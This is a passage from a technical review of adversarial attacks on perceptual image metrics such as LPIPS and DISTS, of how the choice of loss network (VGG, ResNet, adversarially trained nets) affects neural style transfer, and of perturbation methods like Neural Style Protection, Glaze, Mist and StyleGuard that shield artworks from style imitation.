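| LPIPS, AlexNet | 64% | 78% | 82% | 92% | 20% |
| LPIPS, VGG | 77% | 88% | 66% | 90% | 11% |
| DISTS | 27% | 21% | 67% | 91% | 72% |

LPIPS fell from the best metric in the table to worse than pixel distance, which is too simple for a small perturbation to change much. DISTS performed best under attack. It also uses a neural network, but compares statistics over the whole image instead of matching features position by position. Like E-LPIPS, it replaces max pooling with a smoother kind. A deep network can therefore be accurate without being as fragile as LPIPS, although altering one pixel still reversed two thirds of the correct DISTS rankings.

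Ghildyal and Liu also ran the attack in reverse, perturbing the worse copy until LPIPS ranked it as the better one. This overturned 60 per cent of the correct rankings by LPIPS with AlexNet. Such an attack could mislead anyone comparing super-resolution programs by their LPIPS scores. Ghildyal and Liu give copyright detection as an example of the opposite danger, in which someone uploads a protected picture with invisible changes so that an automatic comparison no longer finds the match. Some researchers have also proposed using LPIPS to limit the size of adversarial perturbations. The first attack by Kettunen and colleagues is a warning against this, because an image can look completely different and still be within the limit.

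These numbers have two limitations. Ghildyal and Liu checked by eye that the perturbations were invisible but didn't repeat the human test with the perturbed images. The changes were small, averaging about one level out of 255 for the iterated attack on LPIPS. More seriously, the share of overturned rankings depends heavily on the images. On another dataset, PieAPP, where Ghildyal and Liu kept only pairs with a clear favourite, the iterated attack overturned 3.7 per cent of the correct DISTS rankings at 256 × 256 pixels. On CLIC, a dataset from an image compression contest, it overturned 87 per cent at the same size. The figures were 6 and 99.5 per cent for pixel distance, and 73 and 100 per cent for LPIPS with AlexNet, which did badly on both datasets. Whatever the metric, a ranking flips easily when the two copies are almost equally far from the reference, so these percentages can be used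 to compare metrics on the same images but not to measure how sensitive a metric is.

### Transfer between metrics

For black-box attacks, Ghildyal and Liu computed perturbations against the AlexNet version of LPIPS and applied them to other metrics. Besides the iterated attack, they used a spatial attack called stAdv, which moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values. They discarded every case with a visible change, which left 2,726 triplets on which the spatial attack had succeeded against this version of LPIPS.

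On these triplets, 20 steps of the iterated attack overturned 35 per cent of correct rankings for LPIPS with VGG, 26 per cent for LPIPS with SqueezeNet, 24 per cent for DISTS and 8 per cent for pixel distance. Adding the spatial attack raised these to 43, 35, 33 and 12 per cent. An attacker who knows only that a metric probably resembles LPIPS therefore has a fair chance of success. On PieAPP the success rate was much lower, at 11 per cent for LPIPS with VGG and less than 10 per cent for every other metric.

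Some metrics resist transferred attacks but remain vulnerable to white-box ones. The 20-step attack overturned only 9 per cent of WaDIQaM-FR's correct rankings, although the white-box attack had overturned practically all of them. For the 2022 shift-tolerant version of LPIPS with AlexNet, the 20-step attack overturned 8 per cent. That metric's tolerance of small shifts did not protect it from a white-box attack, which overturned almost all of its correct rankings on CLIC.

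The high transfer rates among the three versions of LPIPS fit the idea that the weakness comes from features that all classifiers learn from the same photographs. The results for another metric, PIM, are harder to explain this way. PIM learned from neighbouring video frames, without class labels or human judgements, yet the 20-step attack overturned 33 to 34 per cent of its correct rankings, about as many as for LPIPS with VGG. If the perturbations work by altering patterns that predict an object's class, a network that never learned classes should be less affected. PIM may have learned similar patterns from video, or many of its rankings may have been close and so easy to overturn.

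Ghildyal and Liu also tested E-LPIPS with transferred attacks, and the results were mixed. On PieAPP, the attack overturned 1.4 per cent of E-LPIPS's correct rankings, compared with 11.4 per cent for LPIPS with VGG. On the 2,726 triplets, the 20-step attack overturned 26 per cent for E-LPIPS and 35 per cent for LPIPS with VGG. However, the spatial attack alone overturned 21 per cent for E-LPIPS and only 6 per cent for LPIPS with VGG. This is odd because E-LPIPS averages over shifted copies. Part of the reason may be that E-LPIPS is random, so a close ranking can change between evaluations without any attack unless the average covers enough transformations.

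Transfer is also a weaker test than a white-box attack, as WaDIQaM-FR shows, and the only white-box attacks on E-LPIPS so far appear to be those of Kettunen and colleagues. Nobody seems to have broken E-LPIPS, but there is little sign that anyone outside the original group has tried hard. Later work on robust metrics has mostly changed the network instead of averaging over its inputs: *R-LPIPS* (2023) uses adversarial training, LipSim limits the Lipschitz constant, and *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) starts from adversarially trained image encoders.

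## Style transfer with an adversarially trained loss network

Most style-transfer systems use VGG, a classifier from 2014, although newer networks classify photographs better. *A Systematic Performance Analysis of Deep Perceptual Loss Networks* (Pihlgren, Nikolaidou and colleagues, 2023) lists an ImageNet accuracy of 76.1 per cent for ResNet-50 and 72.4 per cent for VGG-19. ResNet-50 is a 50-layer network built from blocks that each add their input to their output through a residual connection. When researchers replace VGG with ResNet-50 in the method of Gatys and colleagues, the pictures are worse. They are noisy and take on some of the painting's colours but few of its brushstrokes. Possible causes include ResNet's architecture and the fragility of its features.

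### Swapping the weights

Nakano got the idea for his 2019 experiment from a figure in the paper by Ilyas and colleagues. They had repeated their relabelling experiment with several architectures, using the non-robust features of a ResNet-50, and VGG performed far worse than the others. Nakano took this to mean that VGG is bad at picking up non-robust features. If so, a VGG style loss gives an optimiser fewer ways to match the painting with patterns that mean nothing to a viewer. The figure is indirect evidence for this, because VGG could have non-robust features of its own that it doesn't share with ResNet-50.

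An earlier result seemed to fit the idea. In *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018), Mordvintsev and colleagues had made style transfer work with other architectures by adjusting the strengths of the waves that make up the image (its Fourier coefficients) instead of its pixels, and by randomly shifting, rotating and rescaling the image before each pass through the network. Nakano suggests that the random transformations destroy non-robust features and leave robust ones intact, much as random transformations make E-LPIPS harder to attack. But working with waves instead of pixels also changes how the optimiser moves through the space of images, so the improvement could come from that or from the transformations.

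In his own test, Nakano changed only the weights of the loss network, running the same style-transfer code with a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one that Engstrom and colleagues had produced for *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019). For both, the style loss used the outputs of all four stages of blocks, and the content loss used the output of the third. For comparison he also ran VGG-19, with the style loss at relu1_1, relu2_1, relu3_1, relu4_1 and relu5_1 and the content loss at relu4_2. Because the best settings differ between networks, he tried a small grid of settings for each image and picked each network's best output by eye.

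The adversarially trained ResNet did far better than the standard one. Its pictures looked about as good as VGG-19's at first glance, but they were slightly noisier and had artefacts, which became severe when the optimisation started from random noise instead of the photograph. Nakano suspects either the convolution layers, which can cause checkerboard patterns, or ResNet's max pooling, which he had replaced with average pooling only in VGG. Adversarial training changes neither, which would explain why the artefacts remained.

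Nakano's evidence consists of side-by-side pictures, which he chose knowing which network had made each one. He ran no human study and computed no score. Since he treated both ResNets the same way, hand-picking is unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one he describes. The comparison with VGG-19 is much closer, so hand-picked pictures can't settle it. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) reports the same kind of improvement for a smaller network, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, also based on sample pictures.

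Nakano's experiment concerns the harm a fragile loss network does without an attacker. This harm seems greater here than in the trained networks of Kettunen and colleagues. The experiment does not test resistance to an attack, because Nakano perturbed no inputs and trained no transformation network. He instead used the slow method that optimises each picture separately.

Nakano was not convinced that robustness explained VGG's success at style transfer. As a classifier, VGG is only slightly more robust than ResNet, and AlexNet, which had a reputation for poor style transfer, is more robust than VGG. He concluded that adversarial training might be masking some other fault in ResNet. Chris Olah, who had worked with Mordvintsev on the 2018 paper, remarked on another oddity of VGG. Researchers often study a network by searching for the image that most strongly activates one of its units. With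 most networks, this produces recognisable pictures only with tricks such as random transformations. Engstrom and colleagues had found that adversarially trained networks don't need these tricks, and according to Olah, VGG doesn't either.

### Measuring the robustness of a layer

In a published reply to Nakano, Ilyas and colleagues found that AlexNet does work for style transfer if the style loss uses its early layers, conv_1 to conv_4, although the pictures have a checkerboard pattern. They also used separate networks for the two losses and found that a standard ResNet was adequate for the content loss and that only the choice of style network made much difference. This is less surprising if the optimisation starts from the photograph, as it usually does, because the picture then already contains the content. In later experiments, they used a standard ResNet-50 for the content loss and varied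 only the style network.

The style loss depends mostly on early and middle layers, while the robustness of a classifier depends on its final decision. Ilyas and colleagues therefore measured robustness layer by layer. If $f(x)$ stands for a layer's activations on image $x$, their measure is

$$R(f)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{x_1}\big[\max_{x'}\|f(x')-f(x_1)\|_2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{x_1,x_2}\big[\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\|_2\big]}$$

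where $x'$ ranges over all images within a small perturbation budget of $x_1$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are images drawn at random from the dataset. The numerator is the largest change that a small perturbation can cause in the activations, averaged over images. The denominator is the average distance between the activations of two unrelated images. A low value means a robust layer.

For example, suppose that the activations of two random photographs are 50 apart on average in an early layer, and that the worst perturbation moves a photograph's activations by 10. Then $R(f)=10/50=0.2$. If the two numbers are 8 and 6 in a later layer, then $R(f)=6/8=0.75$. The perturbation moves the later layer's activations less in absolute terms, but more relative to the typical distance between photographs. Dividing by this distance also makes layers with different ranges of activation comparable, since multiplying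 all activations by a constant leaves $R(f)$ unchanged. An attack can only approximate the worst perturbation, so measured values may be too low.

By this measure, the first few layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet are almost as robust as those of the adversarially trained ResNet-50. This resolves Nakano's difficulty, because VGG and ResNet can be about equally fragile as classifiers even though their early layers differ greatly in robustness. *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) connects the same idea with the finding that perturbations computed in VGG's features transfer unusually well to other models.

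Ilyas and colleagues then computed the style loss from one layer at a time. With VGG and AlexNet, early layers transferred some of the painting's style, but late layers failed to. Robustness falls with depth in these networks, so either could explain the result. The adversarially trained ResNet helps separate the two because all its layers are robust, and even its last layer alone visibly transferred the style. In this test, robustness therefore predicted style transfer better than depth did, although Ilyas and colleagues also judged these pictures by eye.

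The measure $R(f)$ doesn't quite match the style loss, because it compares activations position by position, whereas the style loss compares Gram matrices, which sum over all positions. A perturbation could change many activations in ways that cancel out in the sum, or change each of them slightly in ways that add up. Replacing $f$ with a layer's Gram matrix would make the measure fit style transfer more closely.

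### Residual connections and peaked activations

Wang, Li and Vasconcelos offered a different explanation in *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer* (2021). By "robustness" they mean that style transfer still works when the loss network has a different architecture. They use no adversarial perturbations.

Wang and colleagues started from the observation that VGG transfers style about as well with random weights as with trained ones. A network with random weights has learned nothing from photographs, so its success can't depend on learned features. They therefore looked for the cause in the architecture, and used random weights to study it. Removing the residual connections from a ResNet-50 drastically improved the pictures. Three further changes, including smaller filters in the first layer and max pooling between stages, brought the results closer still to VGG's.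 Putting the residual connections back into this modified network undid all the gains and gave the worst pictures of the series. Adding batch normalisation (a step that rescales activations during training) and some of ResNet's filter sizes to VGG had much less effect.

A residual block computes its output $F^l$ from its input $F^{l-1}$ as

$$F^{l}=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(r(F^{l-1})+F^{l-1}\big)$$

where $r$ stands for the convolutions inside the block and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The input has already passed through a ReLU, so it is never negative. Once an activation is large, it stays large in the next layer unless $r$ happens to produce an equally large negative value. Wang and colleagues suggest that such a correction tends to create new peaks in other channels. They followed individual activations through the network and found that the largest values grew with depth while many others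 stayed near zero.

They describe this concentration by its entropy, a measure of how evenly a total is spread. They first turn the $N$ activations of a layer into positive numbers that sum to one, and then compute the entropy on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{F_i}}{\sum_j e^{F_j}},\qquad H=-\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

If a layer's four activations are all 1, each $p_i$ is 0.25 and the entropy is 1. If they are 10, 1, 1 and 1, the first $p_i$ is 0.9996 and the entropy is 0.003. Entropy fell with depth in the networks with residual connections and stayed high in those without.

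Peaks have a large effect on the style loss because it squares the errors. Suppose one entry of the painting's Gram matrix is 100 and another is 1. A 10 per cent error adds 100 to the loss for the large entry but only 0.01 for the small one. The optimiser therefore mostly reduces errors in a few dominant patterns and does little to correct the rest.

When Wang and colleagues moved the addition to a different place in the block, ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76 to 62 per cent. They left the network unchanged and modified the loss instead. Before comparing two images, the new loss applies softmax to all activations of a layer, replacing them with the values $p_i$ above.

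To test this, they asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which of two pictures looked more like a given painting. Each worker judged ten pairs, and 30 workers judged each pair. The table shows the share of judgements that favoured the softmax version.

| Softmax version against its rival | Trained weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 against standard ResNet-50 | 83.0% | 84.3% |
| Inception-v3 against standard Inception-v3 | 65.3% | 89.3% |
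| Wide ResNet against standard Wide ResNet | 67.7% | 94.6% |
| VGG-19 against standard VGG-19 | 51.7% | 55.7% |
| ResNet-50 against standard VGG-19 | 66.7% | 76.7% |
| Inception-v3 against standard VGG-19 | 65.3% | 81.3% |
| Wide ResNet against standard VGG-19 | 62.7% | 74.7% |

The margins of error are between 3 and 6 percentage points, so the softmax made no clear difference to VGG-19 but a large one to the other networks. This is stronger evidence than Nakano's pictures. Its main weakness is that the question was only about resemblance to the painting, so a picture could have won even if the brushwork had obscured the photograph.

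### Why the repair works

Wang and colleagues mention that multiplying all activations by a constant below 0.1 also worked, which is a problem for the entropy explanation. *Artistic Neural Style Transfer Algorithms with Activation Smoothing* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) compared a constant of 0.001 with the softmax and two other functions that limit large values, and found that the pictures looked much the same. Both papers relied on visual comparison.

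Multiplying the activations by a constant $c$ can't make them less peaked. It multiplies the content loss by $c^2$ and the style loss by $c^4$, so the image that minimises either loss alone stays the same. In the Gram matrix example, the large entry still counts 10,000 times as much as the small one. Yet the entropy rises, from 0.003 to 0.93 for the activations 10, 1, 1 and 1 when $c=0.1$, because the exponential in its definition depends on the absolute size of the activations. Without the scaling, the softmax increases the ratio between the large activation and each small one from 10 to about 8,100.

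A constant changes the balance between the content and style losses, and the size of the gradients that the optimiser receives. The supplement by Wang and colleagues gives one pair of loss weights for each architecture. If the standard and softmax versions of ResNet shared that pair, their balance between content and style differed greatly, which may explain some of the workers' preference. Nakano reduces this problem by searching for the best settings for each network.

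The balance between the two losses probably doesn't fully explain why the softmax helps, because it also helped in two tasks that each use only one of the losses. When Wang and colleagues reconstructed photographs from ResNet activations, the softmax raised the PSNR from 27.9 to 28.3 decibels. When they generated textures from the style loss alone, it produced more varied patterns. The PSNR gain is small, and the greater variety is a visual judgement. In the texture task, the softmax may have helped by stopping the layers with the largest activations from dominating the sum, which a single constant for all layers can't do.

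### Telling the two explanations apart

Nakano's adversarially trained ResNet has all its residual connections and still transfers style well, so residual connections alone don't ruin style transfer. But adversarial training may produce weights that avoid large peaks, so Wang and colleagues could still be right that peaks harm style transfer. Neither side reported the entropy of the adversarially trained ResNet.

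The results with random weights are a problem for Nakano's original hypothesis. A ResNet with random weights fails at style transfer, yet it has no non-robust features in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, because it did not learn any of its patterns by predicting labels. This objection does not apply to the later idea that fragile layers are to blame, because $R(f)$ is defined for any weights and a random ResNet may well have a high value. Peaks could even cause fragility, if a perturbation can change the few activations that dominate the distance.

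*Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* (2021) tested adversarial training on AlexNet, which has no residual connections. It compared a standard and an adversarially trained AlexNet in a style-transfer method that adjusts the photograph's features to match the painting's and then decodes them into an image. The adversarially trained version kept edges sharper and distorted the scene less. This is again a visual comparison, and the method differs from Nakano's, but the result suggests that adversarial training does more than compensate for residual connections.

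A decisive experiment would compare four networks, two with residual connections and two without, with one of each pair trained in the ordinary way and the other adversarially. Very deep networks are hard to train without residual connections, so 18 layers would be more practical than 50. For each layer, the experimenter would measure $R(f)$ and the entropy, after scaling all layers to the same average activation so that the entropy reflects only the shape of the distribution. The experimenter would then make pictures with single-layer style losses, spending equal effort on tuning each loss, and have viewers judge them without knowing which network was used for which picture.

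If fragility is the cause, quality should vary with $R(f)$ among layers with similar entropy, whereas if peaks are the cause, it should vary with entropy among layers with similar $R(f)$. Multiplying the activations by a constant would be a useful control because it leaves $R(f)$ and the shape of the distribution unchanged. Any benefit that disappears once the loss weights are retuned must have come from the balance of the losses.

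### Accuracy as a guide to choosing a loss network

ResNet's failure at style transfer could be an isolated case, or better classifiers could be worse loss networks in general. Pihlgren and colleagues tested 14 architectures trained on ImageNet, taking features from an early, a semi-early, a middle and a late layer of each. They used the resulting 56 loss networks for four tasks: predicting the similarity judgements collected by Zhang and colleagues, training super-resolution networks as Johnson and colleagues did, tracing roads in aerial photographs, and training autoencoders. They left out style transfer because Johnson and colleagues had reported no scores for it.

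Pihlgren and colleagues found no simple relation between an architecture's accuracy on ImageNet and its performance as a loss network. For each performance score, they ranked the architectures from 1 (best) to 14, using the best layer of each, and then averaged the ranks. The table shows nine of the architectures.

| Architecture | ImageNet accuracy | Average rank, super-resolution | Average rank, all four tasks |
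|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 8.6 | 8.2 |
| SqueezeNet 1.1 | 58.2% | 1.2 | 5.3 |
| VGG-11 | 69.0% | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| VGG-16 | 71.6% | 6.8 | 4.1 |
| VGG-19 | 72.4% | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| VGG-16 with batch normalisation | 73.4% | 11.1 | 9.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.6% | 5.7 | 8.1 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 78.6% | 8.8 | 8.2 |

SqueezeNet, one of the weakest classifiers, was the best loss network for super-resolution, while AlexNet, with similar accuracy, was mediocre, so low accuracy doesn't predict good performance either. Residual connections seem to separate better loss networks from worse ones in style transfer, but not in super-resolution, where ResNeXt-50 has them and ranked above VGG-16. VGG-16 did worse on most tasks with batch normalisation, but the two versions were also trained differently, so the cause is unclear. The choice of layer mattered at least as much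 as the architecture. For super-resolution, the earliest of the four layers was usually best, although this may partly reflect the scoring by PSNR and SSIM, which both reward agreement in fine detail.

*The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between Perceptual Optimization and Assessment* offers some support for Wang and colleagues from outside style transfer. It trained a ×4 super-resolution network with several loss networks, including a VGG-16 with random weights, and averaged four automatic quality measures into one score (higher is better). Without a GAN loss, the random VGG-16 scored 58.0, above a trained ResNet-50 at 54.4 and just below the trained VGG-16 at 59.4. Training on pixel error alone scored 52.0. Adding a GAN loss reversed the order of the ResNet-50 and the random VGG-16, which then scored 62.1 and 55.7. These scores come from other networks rather than from people, so small differences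 may mean little.

Much better human data on style transfer became available in October 2026, when Deng, Ioannou and colleagues published *Perceptually Aligned Evaluation of Style Transfer*. They combined 12 artworks, 6 photographs and 12 methods into 864 pictures, and collected 34,608 comparisons from 264 participants. The original method of Gatys and colleagues had the highest average score for overall preference, ahead of ChatGPT and several recent systems, although its results varied widely between pictures. When participants judged one picture better on style and another better on content, they preferred the one with the better style overall in 80.3 per cent of cases.

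The Gram loss, however, poorly predicted how people would judge the style of a picture. Within the 72 pictures of a single method, its rank correlation with human judgements averaged only 0.04 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). Part of the reason may be that these pictures imitate 12 different artworks, whose Gram matrices differ in size, so their losses are hard to compare. Even so, the result is a reason to trust the workers' judgements that Wang and colleagues collected more than the Gram losses they also reported. They measured those losses with a trained VGG and point out that the losses favour VGG.

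Deng and colleagues also trained a program to predict the human judgements from the features of a fixed network. They tried VGG, ResNet, MobileNetV3 and two kinds of transformer, and VGG-11 gave the best results overall. It also had the best average rank in the comparison by Pihlgren and colleagues. However, VGG-11 isn't necessarily the best network for guiding an optimiser.

*3D Multi-View Stylization with Pose-Free Correspondences Matching for Robust 3D Geometry Preservation* (2026) and *Perceptually Regularized Diffusion Model for Image Super-Resolution* (2026) still use a fixed VGG-19, but some researchers have moved to newer feature extractors. *A Language-Informed Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) uses LPIPS and losses based on two large image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP 2, as baselines for training an image generator. None of these comparisons includes an adversarially trained loss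 network, and nobody appears to have repeated Nakano's experiment with human judges.

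## Perturbed artworks that disrupt style transfer

Because feature extractors are fragile, an artist can also disrupt style transfer by adding a small perturbation to a painting before publishing it. The painting looks the same to people, but software that tries to copy its style produces a bad picture.

### How a painting reaches the decoder

The style networks of Johnson and colleagues process the painting only during training, so perturbing it afterward does not affect them. Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, built a network that takes the painting as an input and needs no retraining for a new style. Their system, usually called AdaIN, has an encoder $f$, which is VGG-19 up to relu4_1 with fixed weights, and a decoder $g$, which turns features back into an image. They trained only the decoder, using about 80,000 photographs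 and as many paintings.

The encoder processes both the photograph $c$ and the painting $s$. AdaIN then computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each channel over all positions, and gives the photograph's features the statistics of the painting:

$$t=\sigma(f(s))\,\frac{f(c)-\mu(f(c))}{\sigma(f(c))}+\mu(f(s))$$

The painting affects the stylised picture $g(t)$ only through two numbers per channel, or 1,024 numbers for the 512 channels of relu4_1.

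Suppose one channel responds to a certain kind of brushstroke, and its activations in the painting have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. At a position where the photograph's activation is 1.5 standard deviations above the photograph's own mean, the decoder receives $2\times1.5+4=7$. If a perturbation of the painting lowers the mean to 2.5 and the standard deviation to 1, the decoder receives $1\times1.5+2.5=4$ at the same position. The altered mean and standard deviation apply at every other position too, whatever the photograph shows. The decoder can work as intended and still produce the wrong picture, because Huang and Belongie trained it to output an image whose VGG features match the ones it receives.

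Averaging over positions protects these statistics from random noise much better than from an attack. In a 512 × 512-pixel painting, relu4_1 has 64 × 64 = 4,096 positions. Independent random changes of about 0.5 in each activation would mostly cancel and move the mean by about 0.008. An attacker who follows the gradient can try to push the activations at all positions in the same direction, and if each one rises by 0.5, the mean also rises by 0.5.

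Perturbing the photograph has a different effect. The formula subtracts the photograph's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so changes to these two numbers disappear and only changes to the spatial pattern remain. This fits an observation in *Artwork Protection Against Neural Style Transfer Using Locally Adaptive Adversarial Color Attack* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2024). The Feature Disruptive Attack, an earlier method that perturbed the photograph, distorted the scene but left the style unchanged.

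### Neural Style Protection

An artist can't know which style-transfer system someone will use. Li, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Style Protection*, reasoned that decoders vary a great deal between systems, whereas many systems share the same encoder. They therefore ignored the final picture and attacked the style representation $\Phi(s)$, which is whatever a system extracts from the painting before decoding. For AdaIN, this means the channel statistics. Their perturbation $\delta$ solves

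$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 8/255}\;\sum_i\lambda_i\,D\big(\Phi_i(s+\delta),\,\Phi_i(s)\big)$$

where $D$ is the mean squared difference, $i$ runs over three systems and the weights $\lambda_i$ balance them. The first system is AdaIN. The second, CAST, has a similar design, but its developers trained the VGG-19 encoder further. The third, AdaAttN, uses the standard VGG-19 but matches regions of the painting to regions of the photograph, so its style representation depends on both. Li and colleagues averaged over five photographs for this system, so that the perturbation would not depend on a particular one.

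They ran the iterated attack for 50 steps of 0.8/255. Because each step uses only the sign of the summed gradient, the system with the largest gradient could determine nearly every sign. To give the other systems more influence, they added momentum, which carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps. Momentum raised the average effect only slightly, from 0.327 to 0.332 on the scale used below.

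To test the protection, Li and colleagues made 10,000 stylised pictures from 1,000 photographs and 300 paintings. They made each picture once with the original painting and once with the protected one, and measured the LPIPS distance between the two versions. They also tested SANet and ArtFlow, two systems they had not used to compute the perturbation. SANet uses the standard VGG-19, while ArtFlow replaces the encoder and decoder with one reversible network and doesn't contain VGG. The table shows the average distances, where a higher distance means more disruption.

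| Change to the painting | AdaIN | CAST | AdaAttN | SANet | ArtFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 0.064 | 0.011 | 0.036 | not reported | not reported |
| Gaussian noise | 0.096 | 0.286 | 0.106 | not reported | not reported |
| Attack on AdaIN's final picture | 0.301 | 0.130 | 0.142 | 0.224 | 0.093 |
| Attack on CAST's final picture | 0.068 | 0.722 | 0.079 | 0.106 | 0.103 |
| Attack on AdaAttN's final picture | 0.146 | 0.150 | 0.455 | 0.253 | 0.065 |
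| Attack on AdaIN's style representation | 0.443 | 0.182 | 0.248 | not reported | not reported |
| Attack on CAST's style representation | 0.105 | 0.543 | 0.098 | not reported | not reported |
| Neural Style Protection | 0.360 | 0.308 | 0.327 | 0.307 | 0.135 |

Neural Style Protection affected SANet almost as much as it affected the three systems used to compute the perturbation, but it had less than half the effect on ArtFlow. This suggests that the perturbation depends on the encoder. ArtFlow had no noise test, so it is unclear how much of the 0.135 any perturbation of that size would have caused. On CAST, plain Gaussian noise did nearly as well as the full method. This noise was strong for its budget, because with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a variance of 1 before clipping would put almost every change at the limit of 8/255.

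The results for CAST also show that a small change to an encoder can stop a perturbation from transferring. CAST's encoder has the same architecture as AdaIN's and started from the same weights. The perturbation computed on CAST's style representation had a large effect on CAST but scored only 0.105 on AdaIN, about the same as Gaussian noise. Transfer from AdaIN to CAST was somewhat better, at 0.182. This suggests that many of the perturbations exploit quirks of one set of weights instead of patterns that every network learns, though CAST may have weaknesses of its own that are so easy to exploit that the attack finds nothing else.

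Besides LPIPS, Li and colleagues used SSIM, which ranked the five systems differently (SANet's output changed most) but again put ArtFlow last. Both scores measure how much the picture changed, but an artist cares more about whether it imitates their style. A picture could differ from the unprotected version and still be a good imitation.

### The Locally Adaptive Adversarial Color Attack

Guo and colleagues use only one encoder, the VGG-19 of AdaIN, and target its statistics directly. Their objective adds up the changes in the layers relu1_1, relu2_1, relu3_1 and relu4_1:

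$$J=\sum_{l}\Big(\big\|\mu(f^l(s))-\mu(f^l(s+\delta))\big\|_2^2+\big\|\sigma(f^l(s))-\sigma(f^l(s+\delta))\big\|_2^2\Big)$$

The method's name comes from an earlier finding that matching only the means gives a picture the painting's colours, while matching only the standard deviations gives it a similar texture. Since $J$ does not depend on a photograph, one perturbation should work for any photograph that someone later combines with the painting.

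Guo and colleagues use a budget of 80 on the scale from 0 to 255, ten times that of Li and colleagues. To make such large changes less noticeable, they try to hide them among edges and brushwork by altering only the pixels that are brighter than in a blurred copy of the painting. They call these pixels the high-frequency zone. The attack starts from slight random noise and takes 100 steps of size 8.

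They tested it on about 300 pairs of photographs and paintings with five style transfer methods: AdaIN, SANet, the original optimisation by Gatys and colleagues, OST (which computes the match between features in closed form), and EFDM (which matches the whole distribution of each channel's activations instead of two statistics). Many of the outputs had colours that appear in neither the original nor the protected painting.

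Gatys and colleagues match Gram matrices, which don't appear in $J$, but the two are closely related. For channels $i$ and $j$ with $M$ positions,

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}=\mu_i\mu_j+\mathrm{cov}_{ij}$$

and when $i=j$, this is $\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2$. In the earlier example, changing the mean from 4 to 2.5 and the standard deviation from 2 to 1 lowers the diagonal entry from 20 to 7.25. A perturbation that shifts the means therefore tends to move the whole Gram matrix. The method of Gatys and colleagues was in fact the most strongly affected of the five by LPIPS, at 0.608, compared with an average of 0.557.

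Guo and colleagues also measured how far apart stylised pictures are when the photograph is the same and the painting is a completely different one. They did this with EFDM, to test a new measure of colour distance that compares colour histograms. Their figures provide a useful yardstick for the attack:

| Two EFDM pictures of the same photograph | LPIPS | SSIM | Colour distance |
|---|---|---|---|
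| Made with two different paintings | 0.546 | 0.407 | 0.298 |
| Made with a painting and its protected copy | 0.572 | 0.367 | 0.180 |

Protecting the painting changed the picture slightly more than using a different painting would have, as measured by LPIPS and SSIM, but shifted the colours only a little over half as far. The comparison is rough because the two rows come from different sets of images. Neural Style Protection averaged 0.332 on its three known systems, about 60 per cent of the distance between two different paintings, although the two figures come from different systems and photographs.

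The stronger effect requires a more visible change to the painting. The protected paintings had an LPIPS distance of 0.404 from the originals and an SSIM of 0.613, where 1 would mean identical images. LPIPS probably exaggerates the visible change, since it is overly sensitive to perturbations computed on VGG features, but SSIM, which uses no network, also shows a considerable difference. Guo and colleagues judged the change acceptable based on scores and sample images. In their tests, the stylised pictures kept much more of their structure at a perturbation budget of 10 than at 80, so a perturbation as small as that of Li and colleagues would offer far less protection.

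Guo and colleagues compared their colour attack with a universal perturbation, a single pattern meant to work on any image, using the same budget. The universal pattern changed the paintings more (an LPIPS distance of 0.574) and the stylised pictures less (0.486 on average). But the average colour distances were nearly equal, at 0.141 for the colour attack and 0.136 for the universal pattern, and by SSIM the universal pattern did more damage to OST and SANet. The colour attack's main advantage is therefore similar or greater disruption with less change to the painting. They also found that it works better on abstract paintings than on realistic ones, possibly because bold colours and sharp edges hide changes better.

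These tests provide little evidence about whether the perturbation transfers to other encoders. AdaIN, SANet, EFDM and the method of Gatys and colleagues all analyse the painting with VGG-19, so the tests varied the matching rules and decoders but not the features. The ArtFlow test by Li and colleagues remains the better evidence on transfer between encoders.

### Glaze, Mist and diffusion models

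People who want to imitate an artist today are more likely to use a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step, usually guided by a text prompt. One such model, Stable Diffusion, needs an encoder to convert an existing picture into a compressed code. Someone can give the model a single artwork to edit, or train it further on a few of an artist's works until it can produce new ones in the same style. Both uses require the encoder, so a perturbation can again target the encoder's features instead of the final picture.

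*Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) uses style transfer to choose the target of its perturbation. It first makes a copy of the artwork in another style, such as that of a van Gogh oil painting, then perturbs the original so that its features move towards those of the copy. Because both images show the same scene, the perturbation mostly changes style features. Glaze limits the visible change by LPIPS distance instead of a fixed budget per pixel, so it depends on a metric that is itself open to attack.

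Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *StyleGuard* that Mist moves the encoder's output towards that of a repeating black-and-white pattern and makes the noise harder for the diffusion model to predict. StyleGuard uses the statistics of Huang and Belongie. It pushes the means and standard deviations of several encoders' features away from those of the original and towards those of a painting in another style. Its developers expected these global statistics to survive cropping and resizing better than the position-by-position distance that Mist uses.

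In one set of tests, a diffusion model was trained on either clean or protected paintings and scored on precision, roughly the share of its pictures that resemble those of a model trained on clean paintings. Precision was 0.60 without protection, 0.15 with Glaze, and zero with Mist and StyleGuard. After simple cropping and resizing, it rose to 0.40 for Glaze and 0.46 for Mist but only to 0.05 for StyleGuard. One method of cleaning the images raised precision for Glaze to 0.60, the same as without protection, while StyleGuard stayed at zero. StyleGuard's developers had prepared it for this kind of cleaning, and they acknowledge that it is less effective against commercial image-enhancement software.

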